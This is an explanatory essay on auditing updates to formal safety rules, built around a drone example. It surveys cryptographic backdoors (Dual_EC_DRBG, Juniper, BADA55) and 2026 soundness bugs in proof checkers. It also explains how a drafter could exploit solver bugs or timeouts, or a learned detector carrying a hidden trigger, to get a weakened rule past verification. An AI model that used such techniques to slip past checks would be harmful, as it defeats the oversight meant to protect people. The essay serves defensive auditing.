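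One option is to require that the broadcasts don't depend on the cargo at all. Clarkson and Schneider call the general form of this requirement *observational determinism*, which means that if two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they must look the same throughout. Refinement preserves this, because removing possible flights can't create a new pair that differs. An auditor can test it by *self-composition*, which gives two copies of the system the same public inputs but different cargo. The solver then looks for a moment when their broadcasts differ. This turns a question about secrecy into an ordinary safety question about the pair, although the pair has many more possible states than one copy. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends the technique to more kinds of requirement and applies existing verification tools to high-level industrial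 designs.

Observational determinism can be too strict for systems that need some unpredictability, so researchers have also looked for kinds of refinement that preserve secrecy. Mantel (2001) proposed a set of permitted changes and proved that they preserve restrictions on information flow. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* (2006) requires that a refinement reveal no more than the original specification did. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* treats a specification as a condition on whole programs, so a new specification refines the old one only if the old one accepts every program that the new one does. This preserves any hyperproperty in the original specification and suits a system in which the hardware accepts or rejects whole programs.

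Ordinary refinement has missed information leaks in real designs for aircraft software. ARINC 653 is a standard for operating systems that keep several applications separate on one aircraft computer. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) uses refinement with added security conditions and reports six ways to leak information in the standard and in systems that implement it. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that two leaks already known in the single-core version of ARINC 653 also exist in the multicore version.

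Sun and colleagues explain how an ordinary refinement proof can miss such a leak. Program A may send messages to program B, but B may not send information to A. The send function reports to A when B's message queue is full, so B can signal to A by filling or emptying the queue. A refinement proof that compares only the messages in the queues accepts this function, because the messages are correct. Their method also checks that each step reveals information only where the matching step of the specification does, and that the policy treats both steps alike. They found that this did not add much work to the proofs.

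### Deleted duties to act

Suppose the old drone rule also requires the drone to land within 60 seconds of a low-battery warning, and the new version leaves this out, so the drone may now hover until it falls. An auditor who compares only the first 30 seconds after the warning will find no difference, because a drone still in the air at that point could still meet the old deadline.

The comparison has to cover more than 60 seconds, which is over 600 steps if the controller acts ten times a second. Long searches can be slow. *ESBMC-PLC* tested small controller programs with hidden faults that appear only after a certain number of cycles. In the programs with two counters, the tool took 0.05 seconds to find the earliest faults and 50 seconds to find the latest, which appeared after 47 cycles. It searched no further than 64 cycles.

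If the old rule required the drone to land "eventually", without a deadline, no finite search could find a violation, because the drone might still land however long it has hovered. Clarkson and Schneider use the standard distinction between *safety* properties, whose violations show up in finite time and can't be undone, and *liveness* properties, which require something good to happen that always remains possible. "Land within 60 seconds" is a safety property and "land eventually" is a liveness property. The simulation method from the previous section can miss a deleted duty of either kind if it compares only the steps the two machines may take and ignores those they must take.

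To find this kind of weakening, the solver has to look for infinite traces, such as one in which the drone keeps returning to the same hovering state. Tools commonly extend a complete recording by repeating its final state forever, so one that ends with the drone in the air counts as a failure to land. The auditor can't do this with a truncated recording, because the drone may have landed afterward.

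Giving every duty a deadline is simpler. The auditor can also list each duty in the old rule and use the solver to check whether the new rule implies it.

### Gaps that every version shares

The original drone rule does not mention parcels, so it allows a drone to hover 10 metres above somebody and drop a heavy box. If the new rule also allows this, the comparison passes, because refinement only guarantees that the new version is no worse than the old one. The comparison will keep passing however many times the authority updates the rule.

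Some inherited gaps are much harder to see. Suppose a rule limits how fast a drone may approach a person by requiring that its closing speed divided by its distance from them be at most 0.5. In Lean, any number divided by zero is zero, so when the drone hits the person and the distance is zero, the result is zero and the drone complies with the rule. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' software raised 1,518 warnings about possible division by zero.

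Gaps also spread when people copy a specification. One Olympiad problem in the same study asks for a proof of an inequality about triangles and for the cases when equality holds. Several groups used a Lean version that included only the inequality, while the company Harmonic's version includes both parts. Comparing the incomplete copies with each other would not have revealed the omission, which was visible only by checking against the original wording.

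An auditor therefore has to compare the rule with something other than its predecessor, such as the purpose stated in the log entry or reports of past accidents. AI models can help compare the rule with its stated purpose but may raise many false alarms. In a test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its alarms were correct.

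An auditor can also have an AI system look for the most harmful behaviour that the rule permits. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Harmonic's system Aristotle solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős with a surprisingly simple proof, because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, a mistake nobody had noticed before. Similarly, if an AI system can write a drone program that ignores people and still prove that the program complies, the auditor has found a gap. Closing the gap makes the rule stricter, so the corrected version will pass the comparison.

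### Timeouts and wrong answers

No tool can settle every comparison. Donaldson (2026) notes that most interesting questions about programs with unlimited memory are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program. Questions about finite systems are decidable, but these systems often have too many states to search.

Solvers can also be unpredictable. Donaldson describes how renaming a variable or reordering statements can make a successful proof fail or run out of time. At AWS, engineers have seen verified code stop passing after small, apparently unrelated edits, which has delayed some releases. If many harmless updates time out, officials may get used to approving them anyway. Someone who wants to weaken a rule could then write the weaker version in a form the solver can't handle. The authority should treat a timeout as a failure and ask the drafters to simplify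 the rule or supply a proof.

An AI system that searches for counterexamples doesn't remove this problem. Kang and Kim prove that if a question is undecidable in general, any search that stops after a computable number of attempts will miss infinitely many answers that exist, however good the AI system's guesses are. An unsuccessful search is therefore weaker evidence than a proof that no counterexample exists.

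Even a definite pass may be wrong. Chip designers use *equivalence checkers* to confirm that a hardware design does the same thing as a software description of it, and may rely on the result when they approve the design. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial checkers by *fuzzing*, or running a program on many randomly generated inputs. They found 16 bugs, nine of which made a checker accept something it should have rejected. The other seven made it reject something correct. The vendors had confirmed 12 by publication, and Donaldson reports that they have since fixed the bugs.

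The researchers generated short programs that take no input and always produce the same result. They ran each program to find that result, then used the checker to compare the program with a trivial hardware design that had the same output. If the checker reported a mismatch, its counterexample showed the value it had wrongly calculated, and the researchers could then often get it to "prove" that the wrong value was correct. One checker accepted 252 as the output of a program whose correct output is 255. Every bug involved a combination of language features, but the vendors' hand-written tests could thoroughly check only individual features.

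SMT solvers have had similar bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how the widely used solver cvc5 found no solution to 2x + y = 4, although x = 2 and y = 0 is one. The solver had treated x and y as binary digits, which would make 2x + y at most 3, without checking that they were limited to 0 and 1. In a comparison of specifications, "no solution" means that the new rule passes. TBTL found and fixed the bug, and the fix became part of cvc5 in February 2026. The bug affected a special kind of arithmetic used in cryptography, so it would not have changed the result for the drone rule.

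Donaldson isn't fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice. An accidental bug would hide a weakened rule only if it affected the exact query that should have revealed it, which is unlikely. But Pardalos and colleagues point out that someone could exploit a bug to get malicious code through verification. A drafter who knew about a bug in the solver could write a weakened rule that triggers it.

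Auditors can make this much harder by using a second solver with different code. *FCP* runs two verification methods independently and rejects a proof from one if the other reports a failure. Auditors should also regularly test the tools on weakened rules with known counterexamples. The best protection is a solver that produces proofs a separate checker can verify, although the result then depends on that checker.

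### Why a chain of passing updates cannot drift

If version 2 of a rule refines version 1, and version 3 refines version 2, then version 3 also refines version 1:

*permitted(version 3) ⊆ permitted(version 2) ⊆ permitted(version 1)*

This works for any number of updates. After a hundred of them, the drone still may not do anything that the first version forbade.

People who review each change by eye can't offer this guarantee. Suppose they accept any update that shortens the required distance by no more than 5 percent. If the authority cuts it by the full 5 percent every three months, the original 10 metres shrinks to 10 × 0.95²⁰, or about 3.6 metres, in five years. The refinement check would reject the first of these changes.

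The guarantee holds only if every update passes, including emergency ones. After a justified relaxation, it extends back only to the relaxed version. The terms must keep their meaning. If an update replaces metres with feet, the auditor needs a correct translation between the two versions, and the translations must still work when combined over several updates. The guarantee doesn't cover secrecy or other requirements that refinement doesn't preserve.

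The world model has to stay the same too. Otherwise, a temporary change to the model can permanently weaken the rule:

| Version | World model | Drone rule | Comparison with the previous version, under the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People may be outdoors at any hour | Stay 10 metres away at all hours | None |
| 2 | Nobody is outdoors at night | Stay 10 metres away during the day | Passes, because there is nobody to approach at night |
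| 3 | People may be outdoors at any hour | Stay 10 metres away during the day | Passes, because the rule has not changed |

Both comparisons pass, but the drone may now fly into a person at 2 a.m. Version 3 looks like an improvement because it corrects an unrealistic assumption. An auditor could have caught the problem at version 2 by testing whether the new model still allowed every situation the old one did.

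A later auditor can still find such a weakening by comparing the newest rule directly with every earlier one under the current model. For a rule with a hundred versions, this takes 99 comparisons. Each counterexample should correspond to a relaxation that the authority openly approved, and the auditor should investigate any that does not.

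## Specifications built to hide a weakness

Suppose a new version of the drone rule lets a drone come closer than 10 metres to people once it receives an emergency code. To keep the code secret, the specification contains only its hash. Anyone can read this exception, but only someone who has the code can use it, and the hash doesn't show who that is. The rescue service may be the only one with the code, or the official who drafted the rule may have it too. A solver comparing the new rule with the old one would have to find a code with the right hash, which is practically impossible, so it would probably time out.

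An auditor would at least notice that exception, but in a well-known cryptography case, the suspicious constant looked like an ordinary part of a calculation.

### Two points on a curve

Encryption programs need a constant supply of random numbers. They usually use a *pseudorandom generator* to stretch a small amount of true randomness into a long series of numbers. Some of these become secret keys and others are sent openly over the network, so nobody who sees one number should be able to predict the next.

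In June 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four pseudorandom number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added together, and s·Q means Q added to itself s times. Computing s·Q is easy even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to work out s from Q and s·Q.

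At each step, the generator has a secret number s. It computes s·Q and outputs most of the digits of that point's first coordinate. It also computes s·P, whose first coordinate becomes the next secret number. Now suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = d·Q. They can multiply the point behind the output by d:

*d · (s·Q) = s · (d·Q) = s·P*

This gives them the next secret number, and with it every later output, although they never learned s. With ordinary numbers, Q might be 7 and P might be 21, so d is 3. If s is 5, the output is 35. Multiplying that by d gives 105, which is also 5 × 21, the next secret number. Anyone could find this d by dividing 21 by 7, but there is no known practical way to do the same with points on the curve.

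A suitable d exists for any Q that the designers could have chosen. Someone who picks d first can easily compute a matching Q, but nobody can recover d from P and Q alone. The published points therefore look the same whether or not the designers picked d first. P was the curve's usual starting point, but the standard did not explain where Q came from.

### Warnings before and after publication

In *Dual EC* (2015), Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen reconstruct the history from emails, drafts and patent filings. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who was working on a parallel standard, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He said it could instead have come from a standard public method, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

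Two Certicom employees described the back door in a patent application in January 2005. The application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST's standard, and drew almost no attention for years. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points but recommended against doing so. Products that needed government certification had to use the original points.

In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented the problem at a cryptography conference. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, they replaced Q with a point for which they knew the secret number. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so they had to try 65,536 possibilities, of which about half were points on the curve. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's secret state. They said only that they did not know how Q was chosen, and therefore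 did not know whether the designer had the secret number. They explicitly did not accuse NIST of planting a back door.

*Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier, 2007) brought the warning to a wider public. NIST answered in a letter that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard. By 2013, dozens of commercial cryptographic libraries offered it, and one, from RSA Security, used it by default.

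In September 2013, *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger and colleagues) reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NIST immediately advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST (2014) then removed it from a draft revision, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015) describes the final version of June 2015, which does not include it.

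### What is known about intent

The mathematics and the source of the generator are both certain. Kelsey's *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (2014) states that the NSA provided the generator and that NIST had many reasons to reject or modify it. The attack also works in practice. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen describe experiments in which they and others put their own points into real encryption software. In the easiest case, a small cluster of computers broke a connection in under three seconds.

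Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA kept the secret number for the original Q. The case for deliberate sabotage is strong but indirect. According to Ball and colleagues, classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 NIST standard that two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in 2007. Their article doesn't name Dual_EC_DRBG, but the description fits. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made the generator RSA's default. But Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow.

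A later change to the standard is harder to interpret. The 2006 version let programs mix extra data into the generator, which often blocked the back door. In March 2007, NIST added a step that made the back door usable again. The official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's secret state. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* suggests that the NSA noticed the problem and persuaded NIST to make the change, but labels this a theory.

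NIST could have acted in 2004 without resolving any of this. Q's designer had an opportunity to cheat, and NIST could have removed that opportunity by publicly choosing another point.

### One constant in Juniper's firmware

Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in ScreenOS, the operating system of devices that encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's. In December 2015, it announced that it had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt this traffic. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, worked out what had happened by examining dozens of ScreenOS versions.

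In 2012, somebody with access to Juniper's source code replaced one 32-byte coordinate of the point Q. They also changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test so that the test still passed. Juniper's official releases contained the new Q for more than three years. The output looked as random as before, so no test of it could have revealed the change. Whoever chose the new Q presumably knew its secret number, but nobody has publicly established who that was.

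The attack also depended on changes from 2008 that, as far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made. The company said that ScreenOS passed the output of Dual_EC_DRBG through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack. But two routines shared a counter that had already reached its limit when the second generator was due to run, so in the default configuration that generator never ran. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed this, as did several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in that code. The attack needs at least about 26 bytes of a random value that the device sent unencrypted, and the same release lengthened that value from 20 bytes to 32.

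To confirm the attack, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed a Q whose secret number they knew, and set up three kinds of connection. They decrypted each one using only its recorded traffic.

Juniper's first repair restored its original Q. The company has never explained how it generated that point, so customers could not know whether somebody held the secret number for it too. Juniper committed to removing the generator only after press coverage of the research.

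If the specifications had been logged, an auditor comparing the versions would have seen immediately that Q had changed. But the refinement check could not have determined which version was safer, because the two generators produce different numbers. The auditor would have had to ask the authority why it changed Q and how it chose the new value.

### What to ask about every constant

The signing authority should publish a derivation for every constant, threshold and exception list in a specification, and a new one whenever any of them changes. An assurance that the values were generated securely is not enough. According to Kelsey, the NSA gave roughly that assurance about P and Q, and outsiders had no way to check it. The auditor should also reject the argument in NIST's 2007 letter that there is no evidence anyone has the secret number. Anyone who had it would have every reason to hide it,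 so the lack of evidence means very little.

When any value would work, a fixed public procedure should generate it. Certicom's patent application described generating Q by hashing a published string and converting the result into a point. The designer of a back door has to start with d and calculate Q from it. If a hash determines Q, the designer has no advantage over anyone else in finding d.

The auditor should also ask for a proof that the guarantee holds even against the person who chose the constants, and check carefully what that proof assumes. Daniel Brown, one of the two inventors in Certicom's application, published a security proof for a version of the generator in March 2006. According to the archived Wikipedia article *Dual EC DRBG*, the proof relied on Q being random. It therefore did not cover a Q constructed from a secret number. For the drone, the auditor should ask whether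 it stays 10 metres from people whatever message it receives, including one from someone who knows the emergency code.

Sometimes a different design makes the constant harmless. Shumow and Ferguson suggested giving each copy of the generator its own random Q and dropping about half of each output instead of 16 bits. The authority could similarly replace the permanent emergency code with a new one for each rescue, and log each code's release.

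These questions need reviewers who can judge the answers without help from the author. In an internal draft on Dual_EC_DRBG, Kelsey wrote that the subject was at the limit of his competence and asked for someone, perhaps from the NSA, to check the text. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology later recommended that NIST hire more experts and be able to reject the NSA's advice.

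### A million innocent derivations

A public derivation offers less protection than it seems to, because its author may have tried many others first. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with elliptic curves. It is written as satirical advice to a saboteur who secretly knows how to break a small fraction of all curves.

Some standards derive a curve by hashing a published starting value, the *seed*, and call the result "verifiably random". The BADA55 Research Team points out that users can verify the hash but not whether the seed was chosen at random. A saboteur can try seeds until one produces a weak curve. In place of a real weakness, the team looked for a curve with a coefficient that began with the characters BADA55EC, which happens about once in four billion attempts. It found one within seven hours using 41 graphics processors.

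The German consortium Brainpool tried to prevent this by taking its seeds from the digits of π and e, which nobody can choose. But somebody still has to choose the rest of the procedure. The team listed choices that would each sound natural in a standard:

| Choice in the derivation | Options used |
|---|---|
| Mathematical constant, such as π, e or cos(1), or its reciprocal | About 34 |
| Where to start reading its digits, and whether to round | About 3 |
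| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of a counter | 9 |
| Length of the input | 6 |
| Byte order | 2 |
| How to get the seed for one coefficient from the seed for the other | 8 |

These rounded figures multiply to about 880,000, and the team puts the total at about a million. It then looked for the characters BADA55 anywhere in one coefficient, which has a probability of about 1 in 131,000 for each curve. If there are N acceptable derivations and a fraction ε of the results have the hidden weakness, the saboteur can expect N × ε successes, or about eight in this case. The probability of at least one is

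*1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,*

if the results are independent. Even for a one-in-a-million weakness, this is about 63 percent.

The BADA55 Research Team's first published curve used cos(1). Johannes Merkle, who co-wrote Brainpool's internet specification, objected that this choice was arbitrary and that π and e were far more prominent. The team answered with a second curve, which used e and also contained BADA55.

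The team also found that Brainpool's published procedure did not produce Brainpool's own curves, except at the largest size. A procedure that did produce them appeared a few years later. The team concluded that apparently nobody had tried to verify the curves. An auditor should therefore run every derivation, not just check that one exists.

Requiring derivations is still worthwhile. A million attempts would not have helped the designer of Dual_EC_DRBG, because the chance of hitting a point with a known secret number would still have been negligible. Derivations protect much less against flaws common enough to turn up by trial and error. To protect against those, the authority could log the complete procedure first and then apply it to a number that nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a later public lottery. It would have to accept the first result that meets the published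 criteria, since a right to start again would make trial and error possible again.

### Thresholds, approved models and learned definitions

A cryptographer can often take a constant from a lottery because many values work equally well, but the drone's minimum distance has to depend on facts. Suppose the drone flies at 8 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s². It travels 4 metres before braking and 4 metres while braking, and allowing 2 metres for gusts brings the minimum to 10 metres. A drafter who used average values instead of cautious ones might assume a quarter of a second, 10 m/s² and 0.8 metres for gusts, and get 6 metres. Because both derivations look reasonable, the auditor can recalculate the distance under every reasonable combination of assumptions, and should ask for an explanation if the approved value is near the shortest result.

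It is hard to hide a secret in a short threshold like this, since everyone can see that the drone may come within 10 metres. But the threshold can still favour somebody with inside knowledge. For example, an official could set a limit on AI training just above the size of one company's planned run, and an auditor who didn't know about the plan wouldn't notice.

Lists of approved AI models are closer to the Juniper case. If a specification allows only certain models to control the drone, it will probably identify each by the hash of its file. Readers can't tell from a hash how the model behaves, and replacing one hash with another could admit a model that ignores people when it receives a secret signal. The authority should publish its rule for including models and the test results for every model it considered, including those it rejected. Outside auditors also need access to the models to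 repeat the tests.

The comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG is closest when a specification uses a learned component as a definition. Suppose "person" means whatever an approved neural network recognises as a person. The definition consists of millions of numbers, and nobody can give a reason for any one of them. Whoever trained the network could have taught it to overlook anyone wearing a particular pattern, which ordinary test pictures would not include. Publishing the training data, code and random seed would let others repeat the training, but they would also reproduce the back door. The trainer would also have had far more choices to experiment with than the BADA55 team.

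Keeping the network out of the definition would be safer. "Person" would mean any human being in the area, and the world model would treat the network as a sensor that sometimes fails. An operator would then have to prove that the drone keeps its distance despite those failures. This is much harder, and a careless model of the sensor's errors could still hide the pattern.

The auditor of a safety specification has an easier task in some ways than the reviewers of Dual_EC_DRBG had. Finding that algorithm's secret number is as hard as breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, but a flaw in a person detector may have no such protection, so outsiders could find it by searching. A drone that hits somebody also leaves evidence, whereas people may never learn that an attacker has decrypted their messages.

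If a sound proof covers every possible input, and the rule plainly requires the drone to stay at least 10 metres from every person, no secret message can create an exception within the world model. An auditor looking for hidden weaknesses can therefore concentrate on exceptions, unreadable definitions, unexplained numbers in the world model, and requirements about secrecy.

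## Testing an approved proof checker for flaws

All these protections fail if the proof checker accepts proofs of false statements. Proof assistants provide the best evidence on how often checkers fail, because in 2026 researchers began using AI systems to attack them.

Testers usually try to make the checker accept a proof of *False*, a statement that no consistent system can prove. Anything follows from *False*, as it does from 0 = 1.

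### Proofs of False in 2026

In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's AI model Claude to search for proofs of False in two widely used proof assistants, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. The search found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel, but it found some in the independent checkers that people use to recheck Lean proofs.

Four months later, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and an attacker who could do that already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. Anyone who checked untrusted proofs with comparator, the statement-matching tool, was safe.

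The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

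In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, De Moura (2026), traces this to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel dropped some parameters of certain nested data types without checking them properly. nanoda checked these parameters but did not verify the name of a type when a proof extracted one component of a larger object. The false proof exploited both bugs at once.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report and released it the same day. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that this bug worked even against comparator and advised users to update nanoda as well. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. An auditor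 who runs an old version of a checker should therefore assume that attackers know its flaws.

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove False that Lean's developers eliminated in September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

One flaw was in how the kernel stored its results about which expressions are equal. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it treated A and C as equal without testing them. The kernel's equality test is limited, and it might not have confirmed that A equals C if it had tested them directly. The result of a test could therefore depend on which tests came before it, and a specially written proof could use this to make the kernel build an inconsistent rule. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits, and nanoda rejected both.

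Another bug caused the kernel to fail to reject a proof when it could not determine whether something was a proposition. The kernel proceeded as if the answer were no and skipped a restriction that applies only to propositions. nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.

The last flaw was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while the kernel runs. The runtime counts the remaining references to each object and can reuse the object's memory when there are none. This counter could overflow and start again, so the runtime could reuse memory that the kernel was still using. The exploit required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were not affected.

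Lean can display a false theorem as proved even when its kernel has no bug. The security company Trail of Bits found a flaw in Lean's function for extracting part of a text while trying out a new code review method with GPT-5.6. Its paper *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof as checked. An approved checker should therefore come with a list of everything it runs on. Lean's developers now require a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because errors in older versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

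### Thirteen bugs in a checker for Linux

The operating system Linux has a safeguard similar to hardware that requires a proof. Users can load small programs into Linux's core only after a built-in analysis confirms that they are safe. Because the analysis is imprecise, it also rejects some safe programs.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte space. The first block is n bytes long, and the second starts where the first ends and has at most 800 − n bytes, so the two always fit. But the analysis tracks the second block's start and length separately, and each can be anything from 0 to 800. It therefore calculates that the block could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

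A research system called BCF lets the user supply a proof in such cases. Linux writes down the condition

*P ∧ ¬C,*

where P describes how the program reached this point and C requires the block to fit. The proof must show that no values satisfy this condition, just as a comparison of two specifications passes when the solver finds no exception. For the example, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, small enough for a drone to check.

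BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of code. While writing a formal description of it, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, and some bugs let it access memory outside the permitted area. For certain kinds of step, the checker read the premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. Even the genuine 33-step proof includes one step that BCF did not check. Cai and colleagues showed that a forged proof could load an unsafe program into the Linux kernel.

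### Separate checkers and copied code

A second checker helps only if it rejects some of the false proofs that the first one accepts. It is less likely to do so if its developer based it on the first. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a Lean checker written in Lean, but Carneiro derived it directly from the official C++ kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the checker probably shares some of the kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation".

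The July bug confirmed this. De Moura reports that lean4lean had it too, because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's method for handling these data types. nanoda's author had written that part separately and included the missing check. The September bug about propositions seems to be an exception, since nanoda had it and lean4lean is thought to have avoided it. Shared underlying software also matters. lean4lean runs on Lean's runtime, so different source code would not have protected it from an error there.

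Developers who copy no code can still make the same mistake, especially when nobody has written down exactly what a checker should accept. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, set up the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to run many checkers on the same tests. In the public discussion *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), he said developers had little guidance except the behaviour of the official kernel. A developer who follows that kernel in unclear cases may reproduce its errors.

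By late November, the Lean Kernel Arena was running 36 proof checkers on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 unusual cases in which either verdict is acceptable. The checkers included one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX, but they were less varied than their number suggests because several were versions of one program. Of the 36, 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs, although some declined to judge a few of them. Six of the other nine accepted the same invalid proof, and these six came from four differently named projects.

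Writing these shared tests exposed problems in both of the external checkers that existed at the time, and Lean's developers have since added the July exploit to the tests so that no checker can reintroduce that bug unnoticed. But people can write tests only for errors they have thought of. Carneiro (2024) argues in *Lean4Lean* that soundness bugs tend to survive in poorly tested code because the developer never considered that error.

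### Checkers that come with a proof

A proof that a checker is sound covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. Even an unfinished attempt at such a proof can reveal bugs. Carneiro discovered a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel while trying to verify parts of lean4lean. The July bug was in a part that the verification had not yet reached, and de Moura expects that completing the work would have revealed it.

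Breitner wanted a verified checker sooner. The first attempt, described in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), justified each step of every proof in a simpler logical system. It worked on a large part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. The next one, con-leche, does not need to justify each proof this way because a single proof covers the whole checker. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision.

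Whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they are guaranteed to all hold together in some model in set theory. False holds in no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as Carneiro notes, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents Lean from proving its own soundness unconditionally. The assumption is also fairly modest. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper that translated a version of Lean's logic into standard set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

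*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) acknowledges or implies two other weak points. First, Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could have let a mistake through. Auditors can reduce this risk by using other checkers. The Arena includes an export of con-leche among its tests, and nanoda accepts it. Second, the proof covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler or the runtime, where an error could make the finished program accept something false.

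To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

| Checker | What its developers proved | What an auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | The set theory, the checker that accepted this proof, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
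| con-ron | The Rust code follows con-leche's algorithm | con-leche's proof, the tool that relates Rust code to Lean, and the Rust compiler |
| lean4lean | Parts of it follow Lean's rules | The parts without a published proof, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
| Keel, a replacement for BCF's checker | It accepts a proof only if no values satisfy the condition, and it handles memory safely within fixed limits | The Linux analysis that writes the condition, the formal models of C and of Linux functions, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler |

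Verified checkers can be fast. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in roughly 100 seconds on eight threads. Keel is 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker. Keel's running time and memory use grow at most linearly with input size, so nobody can tie up the system with a short proof that takes hours to check, a protection that a drone would also need.

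### Have independent checkers caught anything?

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned the value of independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), published on 30 July while people were still discussing the Collatz disproof. He knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. nanoda had not caught the false Collatz proof either. Such checkers also require the proof assistant to store complete proofs, which takes a lot of memory.

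Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and mistakes in those rules can make it unsound. In systems such as HOL Light, developers construct the same data types outside the kernel, from a few basic axioms. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction.

Two days later, de Moura concluded instead that checking proofs with a separate program still worked if users kept both programs up to date, because the false proof had needed a different bug in each. Selsam had just found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The documented cases from July to September are as follows.

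| Flaw in Lean's official kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters of nested data types | Did not have this bug, but an outdated version accepted the proof because of another | Had the same bug |
| Selsam's other findings, published on 1 August | Caught all of them | No published result |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Rejected both exploits | No published result |
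| Continuing when unsure whether something is a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have the bug |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime | Not affected | Runs on the same runtime |

De Moura is right that independent checkers stop real exploits. But in each of these cases, somebody was looking for bugs in the kernel and then found out whether nanoda rejected the exploit. None began with nanoda exposing a false theorem that people had already accepted, so Paulson's narrower observation still fits the record. This matters for understanding how people discover bugs, but much less for the pedestrian under the drone. Hardware that required approval from both the official kernel and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the exploits in four of the table's five rows.

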